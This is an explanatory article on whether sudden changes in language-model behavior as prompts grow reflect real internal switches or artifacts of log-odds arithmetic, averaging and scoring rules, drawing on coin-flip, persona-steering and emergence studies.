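# Abrupt Behavior Changes as Context Grows: Real Discontinuities or Artifacts of Measurement?

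## What changes when a context grows, and what "abrupt" can mean

A large language model's behavior can change as its prompt grows, even though its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. In some published experiments the change looks sudden. The model's answers barely change over dozens of examples, then change sharply within a few more. Researchers disagree about whether something changes abruptly inside the model or the measurement makes a gradual change look sudden.

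In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to continue a sequence of coin flips that might come from a fair coin or from some non-random algorithm. The sequence in the prompt kept repeating Heads, Tails, Tails. After six flips, the model continued with flips that looked random. Over the next dozen flips, its output shifted towards repetition, and with 39 flips in the prompt, its predictions followed the pattern closely.

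In a variant of the task, the researchers showed models the flips and asked whether a random process had produced them. For one GPT-3.5 model (text-davinci-003, since withdrawn), the probability of the answer "Random" stayed high up to some number of flips, which varied by pattern, and then fell quickly to almost zero. When the flips were random, the average probability levelled off at around 0.6 as the number of flips grew, so the pattern caused the drop, not length alone.

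### From a prompt to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation. GPT-3.5 handles "Heads" as one token and "Tails" as two, "T" and "ails". It splits a string of 0s and 1s into irregular groups, so Bigelow and colleagues wrote the coin flips as words. A prediction's context is everything that precedes it, and the context length, N, is the number of tokens or examples in that context. The two counts differ (a flip with its comma and space takes two or three tokens), so it matters which one a graph uses.

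Given a context, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. That difference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. When it is zero, the tokens are equally likely.

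Researchers also often work with the logarithm of a single probability, called the log-probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Log-probabilities make changes in small probabilities easier to see, too. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is barely visible on an ordinary plot, but on a logarithmic one it looks as large as a rise from 1% to 100%, because both are hundredfold increases.

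A model can generate text from its probabilities in two ways. It can sample, drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token. If the probability of Tails rises from 49% to 51%, sampled output barely changes, while top-choice output goes from always Heads to always Tails. Both methods are examples of a readout, which is any function that turns a model's internal state or its output probabilities into the number that a researcher reports.

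Internally, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it one after another. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. Within the layers, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, so the word "apple" can have one representation near the start of a prompt and a quite different one a thousand tokens later. Some heads have recognizable functions. A well-known circuit, the induction circuit, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the first half of this circuit.

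A circuit of that sort could continue the coin-flip pattern with no training on it. This is in-context learning, a change in behavior that comes from material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. "Learning" is a slightly odd word for it, because a model with fixed weights is a single mathematical function and a longer prompt is a different input to that function. If something "switches inside the model" as the prompt grows, the only things that can change are the activations and which parts of the network determine the output.

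### Three claims in one word

An "abrupt" change can mean any of three things. A steep change is a large change over a short range of context lengths, whatever its cause. A discontinuity is a break in the curve of behavior against context length, or in its slope, that remains under finer measurement. A reorganization is a shift to different internal representations or computations that produce the behavior. The first two describe the curve and the third describes what happens inside the model, and evidence for any one of them need not be evidence for another.

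Published descriptions often mix these senses. The coin-flip study refers to sharp "phase changes", but its appendix describes the measured curves as smooth. Later, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts for the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with question-and-answer pairs in which every answer fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a new question. The probability of the persona's answer rose slowly at first, then rapidly as it passed about 50%, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. A smooth formula fits these curves well. The paper also warns that behavior might "suddenly and dramatically change" past some amount of context, which is consistent with a smooth curve if "suddenly" means steeply.

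The probability of a behavior can rise steeply even when every example has the same effect on its log-odds. Suppose a model's log-odds of following a pattern start at −10 and each example adds exactly 0.5. The probability of following the pattern is 0.7% after 10 examples, about 8% after 15, 50% after 20, 92% after 25, and above 99% after 30. On a graph of probability, the first ten examples seem to have almost no effect, and the model seems to pick up the pattern somewhere around the twentieth. But the thirtieth example added the same amount to the log-odds as the first, and nothing in the model reorganized along the way.

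In the reverse case, a model's computation changes abruptly but its error changes smoothly. Suppose another model sees pairs of temperatures, one in Celsius and one in a made-up scale, and has to convert a new temperature. With up to forty pairs, it finds the nearest earlier temperature and copies the answer, and its typical error shrinks from 8 degrees to 5 as the pairs accumulate. After that, it works out the conversion rule and applies it. The rule's error also starts at about 5 degrees and then falls slowly, so the graph of the error slopes gently throughout and doesn't show the switch. A researcher could detect the switch by deleting the nearest pair, which ruins the copied answer but hardly changes the calculated one, or by asking about a temperature far from every example.

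Real models show a similar, but not identical, effect. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of unrelated words to open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The order of the words followed a hidden layout, such as a grid. As the lists grew, the models' representations of the words came to mirror the layout. When the models continued a list directly, they could usually produce a word that the layout allowed. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply, even though the layout was about equally present in their representations.

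Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a researcher can decode them but they play no causal role in the response. When a response doesn't use the new representation, the finding is a change of representation but not yet a reorganization in the sense above. This distinction is easy to miss when the representations change so strikingly.

### Why a literal break is hard to define

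A curve has a discontinuity at a point if it still jumps there however far one zooms in. Context length limits how far one can zoom because it grows in whole steps. No prompt contains 20.5 examples, and a smooth curve can run through any finite set of measurements, even one that goes from 2% to 98% in a single step. Counting tokens instead of examples gives smaller steps, but none smaller than one token. A researcher can get finer resolution by weakening the examples, perhaps by adding noise to the pattern, so that the same change takes more of them. If the jump then spreads over many steps, the original change was steep but continuous.

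Physicists faced the same difficulty long ago with phase transitions such as freezing. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that because a bucket of water holds a finite number of molecules, its thermodynamic quantities have no strict break at 0°C, only a change so sharp that it is practically a break. A strict break exists only in the mathematical limit of infinitely many molecules. Physicists study that limit because they can use it to find the points where real, finite systems change sharply.

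The counterpart for prompts would be a family of ever larger tasks. If the invented model that gains 0.5 per example started with log-odds of −100 instead of −10, it would reach 50% after 200 examples instead of 20, but the climb from 10% to 90% would still take about nine examples. Those nine are a much smaller fraction of 200 than of 20, and the fraction keeps shrinking as the starting log-odds fall to −1,000 and beyond. If each graph is rescaled to put the 50% point in the same place, the curves therefore approach a vertical step, and that limit is a true discontinuity.

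Suppose instead that larger tasks come with weaker examples, so the starting value stays at −10 and each example adds only 0.05. The 50% point is again at 200, but the climb takes 88 examples. The rescaled curve looks the same as it did for the small task, and no step ever forms. Whether there is a discontinuity therefore depends on how the family of tasks grows. In both families the model applies the same rule from the first example to the last, so even a discontinuity in the strict sense would not show that the model had reorganized.

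*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a sensible standard for claiming a phase transition. It requires a measurable quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other, changes more sharply as the system grows, and is connected to the mechanism in some way. The quantity is most convincing when it differs from the score being explained, because a jump in test accuracy alone may be an artifact of the test.

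Very few results meet that standard, and the clearest ones concern training, where the amount of training data varies instead of context length. Lavie and colleagues analyze a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the previous token. In the limit of large networks and long sequences, their theory predicts a first-order transition for ordinary softmax attention. At around 300 training examples, the best solution jumps from one attention pattern to another, and the loss (the network's error) drops with it. On the same task, a simplified "linear" attention has an early second-order transition, in which the quantity is continuous but its rate of change is not, and then moves gradually into the copying pattern. Lavie and colleagues add that knowing exactly when a circuit appears is not enough to distinguish a true transition from a gradual crossover, since both can have a well-defined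 timescale. The same caution seems right for context length, where a precise figure for the number of examples a model needs doesn't show which kind of change took place.

A few added tokens can also change a model's behavior abruptly, as they should, when they carry a different kind of information from the earlier ones. For example, adding "Answer in French" to the end of a long English prompt should make the probability of an English reply drop sharply at once. A curve over context length is informative only if each step adds more of the same kind of information, as each new flip does in a series of coin flips.

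*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that task-irrelevant text, such as pseudo-words built from random characters, changes a model's answers to individual questions, while overall accuracy conceals these changes. The effect generally grew as the irrelevant text was lengthened from 10 tokens to 10,000. For GPT-5.5, one measure of the effect had levelled off by 100 tokens, whereas for GPT-5.4 it was still rising at 10,000, and the set of affected questions shifted as the text grew. So when an answer changes as a prompt gets longer, the change may have nothing to do with what the model learns from the added examples. A control like the random flips in the coin experiment, which have the same length and format but no pattern to find, helps to test for this.

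### Where the dispute began

The argument started over model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. They borrowed the term "phase transition" for this. On one arithmetic benchmark, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows a few solved examples before the question, but the effect of the number of examples was not the focus.

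Wei and colleagues recognized part of the measurement problem. On six of their tasks, they computed the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, and found that it improved among small models whose accuracy had not yet risen. They did not think this showed the jumps to be artifacts, because some appeared on plain classification tasks, where partial credit is hardly an issue. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later made the choice of metric their main argument against emergence.

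Others thought both camps were studying the wrong object. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) concludes that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Its criterion comes from David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who ask for evidence that the system has reorganized internally, so that a simpler description of its workings is enough to predict its behavior. Most of the abilities on the 2022 list have not been tested by that standard.

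Researchers then asked the same question about context length. The 2023 coin-flip study claimed to be the first to demonstrate sharp phase changes in in-context learning. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a sudden reorganization of word representations and likened it to the emergent abilities that appear with model size. Lepori and colleagues later extended their experiment.

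A curve over model size compares separately trained networks, and there may be only a handful of them, whereas a curve over context length follows a single network. Researchers can measure that network's behavior and internal activity after every added token. This makes it easier to settle by experiment whether abrupt changes are real when context grows than when model size does, at least for models that are open to inspection. Park and colleagues worked with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, so extending their findings to much larger models assumes that those models change in the same way.

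## How accumulating evidence produces an S-shaped change in probability

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, leads to the same kind of arithmetic as the invented model that gained 0.5 of log-odds with every example. An ideal reasoner weighing two explanations of a growing sequence applies the same rule throughout, yet produces a probability curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off.

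### Two explanations of one sequence

Call the explanations A and B and the context x. Each explanation has a prior probability, which is its probability before the context counts for anything, and each makes the context more or less likely. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probability of A once the evidence is in:

P(A | x) = P(A) P(x | A) / [P(A) P(x | A) + P(B) P(x | B)]

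The posterior of B has the same denominator, which cancels when one posterior is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm then turns the remaining products into sums:

log-odds of A = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ ln [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)]

The first term is the prior log-odds. Each token xᵢ adds a term of its own, which is positive if A made that token likelier than B did, given the tokens before it, and negative if B made it likelier. The sigmoid function turns the total, L, back into a probability:

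P(A | x) = σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This is softmax for two options. It gives a probability of 10% when L is about −2.2, 50% when L is 0, and 90% when L is about 2.2. Below −5 and above 5 the curve is almost flat, because the probability is already within one percentage point of 0% or 100%.

Suppose that a sequence of heads and tails comes either from a fair coin or from a rule that repeats Heads, Tails, Tails, and that each flip is one token. The prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the rule, so its log-odds start at −6.9. The rule predicts every flip with certainty, while the coin gives each flip a probability of one half. Each flip that fits the pattern therefore doubles the odds in favor of the rule, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds.

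| Matching flips | Log-odds of the rule | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 | −3.4 | 3% |
| 8 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0 | 51% |
| 13 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 15 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 20 | 7.0 | 99.9% |

The crossover comes at about the tenth flip, and the probability takes about six flips to climb from 10% to 90%. Each flip adds the same amount of evidence, but the first five raise the probability by three percentage points, while flips nine through thirteen raise it by nearly seventy.

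The prior determines where the climb happens, and the evidence per token determines how steep it is. If each token adds k to the log-odds, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 / k tokens, or about 4.4/k. Suppose the alternative to the fair coin is a coin that lands Tails 60% of the time. When that alternative is true, an average flip adds only about 0.02 to the log-odds, so the crossover comes after roughly 340 flips and the climb takes about 220. Only the evidence differs between the two cases, though an observer might say that the reasoner had a sudden insight in the first and learned slowly in the second.

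Contrary evidence can be much stronger than supporting evidence. The repeating rule can't produce a wrong flip, so one wrong flip reduces its probability to zero. If the rule allowed one error in every hundred flips, a wrong flip would subtract 3.9 from the log-odds, about as much as six correct flips add. A sudden drop in a model's curve can therefore result from ordinary updating on one very informative token.

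### What the coin-flip study measured

Bigelow and colleagues set up almost this comparison in their 2023 study of GPT-3.5. They defined a sequence's randomness as the logarithm of its probability under a random process minus the logarithm of its probability under a non-random one. A fair coin gives any sequence of n flips a probability of 2^(−n). For the non-random process they used 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Roughly, the log odds of a repeating pattern against a fair coin start at −K bits and rise by one bit, or ln 2, with every flip. The prior of 1 to 1,000 in the worked example corresponds to a program about ten bits long.

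The study measured probabilities. To test whether the model judged a sequence to be random, it recorded the probability of "Random" as against "Non" as the next token, for nine patterns. For continuations, it added up the probabilities of all six-flip continuations that fitted the pattern, which 3 of the 64 possible continuations do. Neither measure counts correct answers or takes the model's top choice, so that kind of scoring can't explain the steepness. However, requiring six flips to fit instead of one can delay and sharpen the rise. The curves also differed between two closely related models. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of a fitting continuation rose almost to 1, while the curves for text-davinci-003 were smoother for longer patterns and never rose that high. The study doesn't explain this difference.

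An S-shaped curve does not seem to be enough to show model selection, in which a model predicts from only the most probable hypothesis. Model averaging, in which every hypothesis contributes in proportion to its posterior probability, can produce one too. Bigelow and colleagues took the S-shape as a sign of selection and illustrated averaging with a steady, gradual rise, but averaging also starts flat and then steepens if the prior is lopsided enough. In the worked example, averaging would put the probability that the next flip fits the pattern at 52% after five flips, 60% after eight, 75% after ten and 95% after thirteen. Strict selection would put it at 50% up to the ninth flip and at 100% from the tenth. Only a jump within a single flip would clearly favor selection.

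### A formula for examples and steering

In their later work on personas, Bigelow and colleagues dropped the distinction and equated the probability of a behavior with the posterior of the concept behind it. One hypothesis is the persona and the other is everything else. They also added a second way to change the model's behavior, called activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the model's activations at one layer. To find the vector, they took the average activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracted one from the other. The number m is the multiple of this vector that they add, and it can be negative. Their formula, in the version of March 2026, is:

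log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The effect of one unit of steering is a, the strength of the evidence is γ, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly additional examples lose their force. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite signs, under which matching examples would make the persona less likely. The final equation has the signs shown here.)

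An ideal reasoner in this setting would gain the same amount from each example, so α would be zero. But in earlier measurements, a language model's loss on the Nth example fell towards its floor as a power law, A/N^α. Summing this over all the examples gives approximately γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). The exponent therefore comes from the observed behavior of language models rather than from Bayes' theorem alone.

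The steering term depends on a different assumption, that the model represents a concept along a straight direction in its activations. Moving the activations a distance m in that direction then changes the log-odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) supports this with a derivation that starts from a simplified model of a network. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that is exponential in the steering strength, so the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly.

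Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the evidence equals the square root of N, so the crossover comes at 36 examples.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 |

In this case the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the thirty-sixth adds about 0.08. The probability rises fastest at around the thirty-second example, even though that example adds less than a tenth as much to the log-odds as the first. If a is 1, steering with m = 2 moves the crossover to 16 examples, and m = −2 delays it to 64. With 36 examples in the prompt, moving m from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. Bigelow and colleagues describe this sensitivity near the crossover as a "phase boundary" between behaviors.

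They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of five persona sets contained 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer matching the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree could not be mistaken for the persona. Three of the sets described harmful personalities and two described bleak philosophical views. They drew 100 random prompts for every combination of 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 33 steering strengths, and averaged the probability of the matching answer. They then fitted the four parameters to the averages for 29 of the strengths, a total of 725 values for each model and persona.

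The predictions for held-out data correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For crossover points, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.97. Predictions for the other two models were about as accurate overall, although the correlation for crossover points fell to 0.91 for Qwen. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, took on the personas after only a few examples, and the formula fitted it with r = 0.98. Another task relabeled sentiment, so that a model had to learn from examples that "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had exchanged meanings. This required many more examples and gave r = 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personality traits that the models already tended to show.

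These are impressive numbers for four parameters, but the researchers held out steering strengths, so they could predict the curve at one strength from curves at other strengths that covered the full range of 0 to 128 examples. The test therefore shows that steering shifts the curve in a regular way, but not that someone who has seen only the flat first part of a curve could forecast the rise. A prediction that goes from near 0 to near 1 in about the right place will also have a high correlation with the data even if it misses the exact shape.

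The effect of steering was also linear only up to a certain strength, which varied by persona. Beyond that, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 50%, even with long prompts. In at least one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

### Forecasting the rise from its beginning

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did try to forecast curves from their first few points. They derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example after it has seen n of them:

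p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

P₊ is the probability of an example under the right task and P₋ is its probability under the wrong ones, while ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors. K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The formula looks complicated, but it is just an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by their posteriors, and the log-odds of the right task rise in a straight line:

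log-odds = ln(ρ₊ / ρ₋) + Kn ln(P₊ / P₋)

The coin example is the special case with P₊ = 1, P₋ = ½, K = 1 and prior odds of 1 to 1,000. Unlike the steering formula, this one gives later examples as much weight as earlier ones, and its probability runs between P₋ and P₊ instead of between 0 and 1.

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others: a power law, a variant that stays finite at zero examples, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They first used small networks trained from scratch on artificial sequences from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes in which an unseen state determines which symbols are likely. They then used seven released Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The errors below are relative to the average probability.

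| Law | Synthetic data, fitted to whole curves | Synthetic data, forecast from the first 5% | Released models, fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The laws fit almost equally well when they could use the whole curve. The Bayesian law forecast clearly better than the others on the synthetic data, where every sequence came from one of a few distinct processes, as the law assumes. Its fitted parameters also made sense there. The priors were roughly equal, as in the training data, and K was higher for longer examples. On the released models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Because other laws fit equally well, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

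They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of unwanted behaviors, but with enough examples their posterior still approached its maximum. In terms of log-odds, instruction tuning lowered the starting point but largely didn't change how evidence accumulated.

In a logistic curve in log n, the log-odds grow in proportion to log n, whereas under the Bayesian law they grow in proportion to n. The steering formula ranges between these two, from linear growth when α is 0 towards logarithmic growth as α approaches 1. If laws this different fit the released models about equally well, we can infer little from the measured curves about how the evidence adds up.

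### Why a good fit is weak evidence of a posterior

The parameters can be hard to estimate. The worked example uses b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, but setting b = −30, γ = 21 and α = 0.9 gives a curve that differs by no more than about three percentage points at any number of examples up to 128. The first set implies a prior of 1 in 400 and the second a prior of about 1 in ten trillion, both of which look like zero on a graph of probability. A fitted b is therefore an unreliable estimate of a model's real prior unless the data include precise measurements of very small probabilities.

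Something like this may have happened to Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), who applied the formula to Park and colleagues' word-layout task in *Belief or Circuitry?* They gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a grid and a ring, alternating every 100 tokens, and measured how much probability it gave to the words each layout allowed next. Their prior penalized a layout for the number of bits needed to list its connections, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fits showed such a penalty, and the grid's crossover came later as the share of ring text increased. In one of the two vocabulary conditions, however, the baseline prior reached the lower limit of −15 they had set, which they acknowledge may have distorted the estimate.

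Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a circuit that only copies earlier transitions could not produce this pattern, but the curves alone don't establish this. When more of the text comes from the ring, less comes from the grid, so a copying circuit would also need a longer prompt to get the same number of grid transitions. The ring has 16 connections and the grid has 24, so each ring connection recurs more often on average, which could also make the ring easier to copy. Their overall conclusion, that copying and inference about the layout operate side by side, relies partly on interventions inside the model, which are better suited to the question than the shape of a curve.

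The restriction to two hypotheses is another weakness. "Everything else" is a mixture of many behaviors, and evidence can rule out some of them sooner than others. Suppose a persona has two rivals. Its log-odds against the first start at −8 and gain 1 per example, while its log-odds against the second start at −4 and gain 0.2. The persona's log-odds against both together climb quickly for about five examples, until the first rival is no longer the more probable of the two, and slowly after that. The curve bends even though the reasoner updates on evidence in the same way throughout. Concepts can also overlap. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also affected its belief in anger, which a single pair of alternatives can't capture.

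A learner might start without the right hypothesis and add it partway through. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies this in small models trained from scratch and in released models. The posterior formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed pair of hypotheses.

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to two hypotheses and report that their formula fits averages better than raw data. They compare this with findings in psychology that groups of people can behave optimally while individuals do not. So the fitted curve describes the average of a hundred prompts, and each prompt may follow a different path. Averaging can create a clean S-shape, as it did with the learning curves of AI agents in *EdgeBench* (2026), where the fit improved as more tasks were averaged.

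*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the idea of a posterior. A Bayesian who has seen one head in two tosses and one who has seen twenty heads in forty both give heads a 50% probability. The next few tosses will change the first one's estimate much more than the second's, so a prediction alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of coin tosses or a summary of its counts. They then added new tosses and calculated how many new observations would carry as much weight as the old evidence in each model's predictions.

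An ideal reasoner would treat 64 tosses as 64 observations, whether they appeared as a record or a summary. These models treated them as 20 to 53 observations in a record and 9 to 151 in a summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B adjusted its prediction of the next toss when sixteen further tosses appeared on their own line, but not when the same tosses continued the line of the original record. When a model first reasoned and wrote the counts into its context, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 observations. Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running tally of evidence and instead re-estimate the answer from the text each time.

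This task involves a coin with an unknown bias, so it doesn't test the two-hypothesis formula directly, but the same study also examined steering. When the researchers steered only the last few tokens of a record in the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a 27-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, the effect survived about as well as that of ordinary evidence. Steering applied throughout the prompt, as in the persona experiments, added a constant to the log-odds, as the formula requires. The additive rule therefore seems to hold for continuous steering, but it doesn't hold for every way of writing an answer into a model's activations.

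Theory supports the Bayesian account, within limits. Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models performs Bayesian inference in context if the data meet certain conditions. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), this result does not extend to arbitrary natural-language prompts, although small networks can approximate exact posteriors in controlled tasks. Comparing a model's predictions with a posterior calculated in advance would be a stricter test than curve fitting. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes how to do this by listing every small program that could have produced the examples, so no parameters are fitted to the model under test.

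### Gradual log-odds and the question of a switch

Despite these doubts, the change in behavior is real and steep. Someone who samples a model's answers when the probability of a behavior is 2%, and again when it is 98%, will see almost entirely different behavior, however the results are graphed. But if the log-odds rise gradually, nothing special happens at the crossover, where they pass through zero as they would any other value. In the worked example, steering moved the crossover from 36 examples to 16 without changing what any example contributed, so the crossover can't mark an event in the evidence itself.

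A jump in the log-odds would be a stronger sign of a switch. If the log-odds stayed at −4 for thirty examples and rose to 2 on the thirty-first, the probability would jump from 2% to 88%. With widely spaced measurements, this could look like an ordinary sigmoid. Bigelow and colleagues measured in small steps up to 32 examples, then every eight examples up to 64. Because of this spacing, and because their formula is smooth by design, a good fit to the averages doesn't rule out such jumps in single prompts.

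The obvious check is to plot the log-odds directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this for models that read pieces of scientific evidence one at a time, and reports how far each piece moves the log-odds from their value with no evidence. However, log-odds exaggerate small errors when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If a model's probability wavers between 0.1% and 0.2%, the log-odds move by 0.69, as much as they do for a matching flip in the coin example, so an apparent jump near either end of the curve is weak evidence until repeated measurements confirm it.

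## How scoring rules turn gradual probabilities into jumps

The curves in the previous section show probabilities and log-odds, but most published results show a score, such as the share of answers a rule marks as correct. The scoring rule can bend the curve a second time. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that scoring rules account for many of the sudden abilities Wei and colleagues had reported in larger models. They studied model size rather than prompt length, but much of their reasoning is arithmetic that applies to any gradual change in probability.

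### The argument about model size

The argument starts from the observation that a language model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows. For a family of models with M parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote the loss per token as a power law:

loss = (M/c)^α

Here c is positive and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as M rises. They chose this formula only as an illustration. Because the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, that token's probability is

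p = exp(−(M/c)^α)

and it climbs smoothly towards 1.

Under the exact match scoring rule, an answer gets a point only if every token is right. If an answer has L tokens, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the expected score is p^L. Token edit distance counts the substitutions, additions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The expected count is roughly L(1 − p). Edit distance therefore falls in proportion to the error rate per token, while exact match stays near zero until that error rate is small.

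The remaining premise is that small samples can make gradual improvement look sudden. A model with an accuracy of 0.1% usually scores zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability altogether. Having few large models to test makes the rise look even more sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

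Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is exp(−L(M/c)^α), and multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as increasing c by a factor of L^(1/|α|). A longer answer therefore shifts the accuracy curve to the right without changing its shape, if model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If α is −0.5, a model must be 100 times larger to be as accurate on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. The curve for long answers looks like a jump partly because the graph includes the flat stretch where accuracy is near zero, which for short answers lies off the left edge.

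### The evidence from GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size when they scored the outputs by exact match, but the improvement was gradual when they scored the same outputs by edit distance. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

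In their survey, Berti and colleagues object to both results. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, it is only one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but it is off by 7,000. They therefore doubt that counting edits measures skill at arithmetic. They also point out that the graph for the larger tests has a logarithmic accuracy axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than a rise from 1% to 10%. This second objection seems fair, because above-chance scores show that the small models had some of the ability, but they don't show that the later rise was gradual.

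The other main evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps with a score that BIG-Bench's creators had devised. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the results of a model family in order of size, then

emergence score = sign(i_max − i_min) × (max y − min y) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

where i_max and i_min are the positions of the best and worst results. The formula divides the total change by the size of a typical step. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 and the typical step is 10, so the score is 8.5. Berti and colleagues use this example to argue that the cutoff of 100 in the 2023 paper is too strict. They suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might count as well, though their own example falls below that range too.

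The score would be a poor tool for context length because it depends on where measurement stops. In the previous section's coin example, the odds of a repeating pattern double with each flip. Measuring the probability after every flip gives a score of about 44 if one stops at the 20th flip and about 1,300 if one stops at the 40th. The climb is the same in both cases, but the added steps are tiny and lower the median.

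High scores appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% appeared under just two: exact string match and multiple choice grade, which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. This is suggestive, but the percentage would mean more alongside the share of all tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about chance findings, since there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. (They put the number at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to 88,000.)

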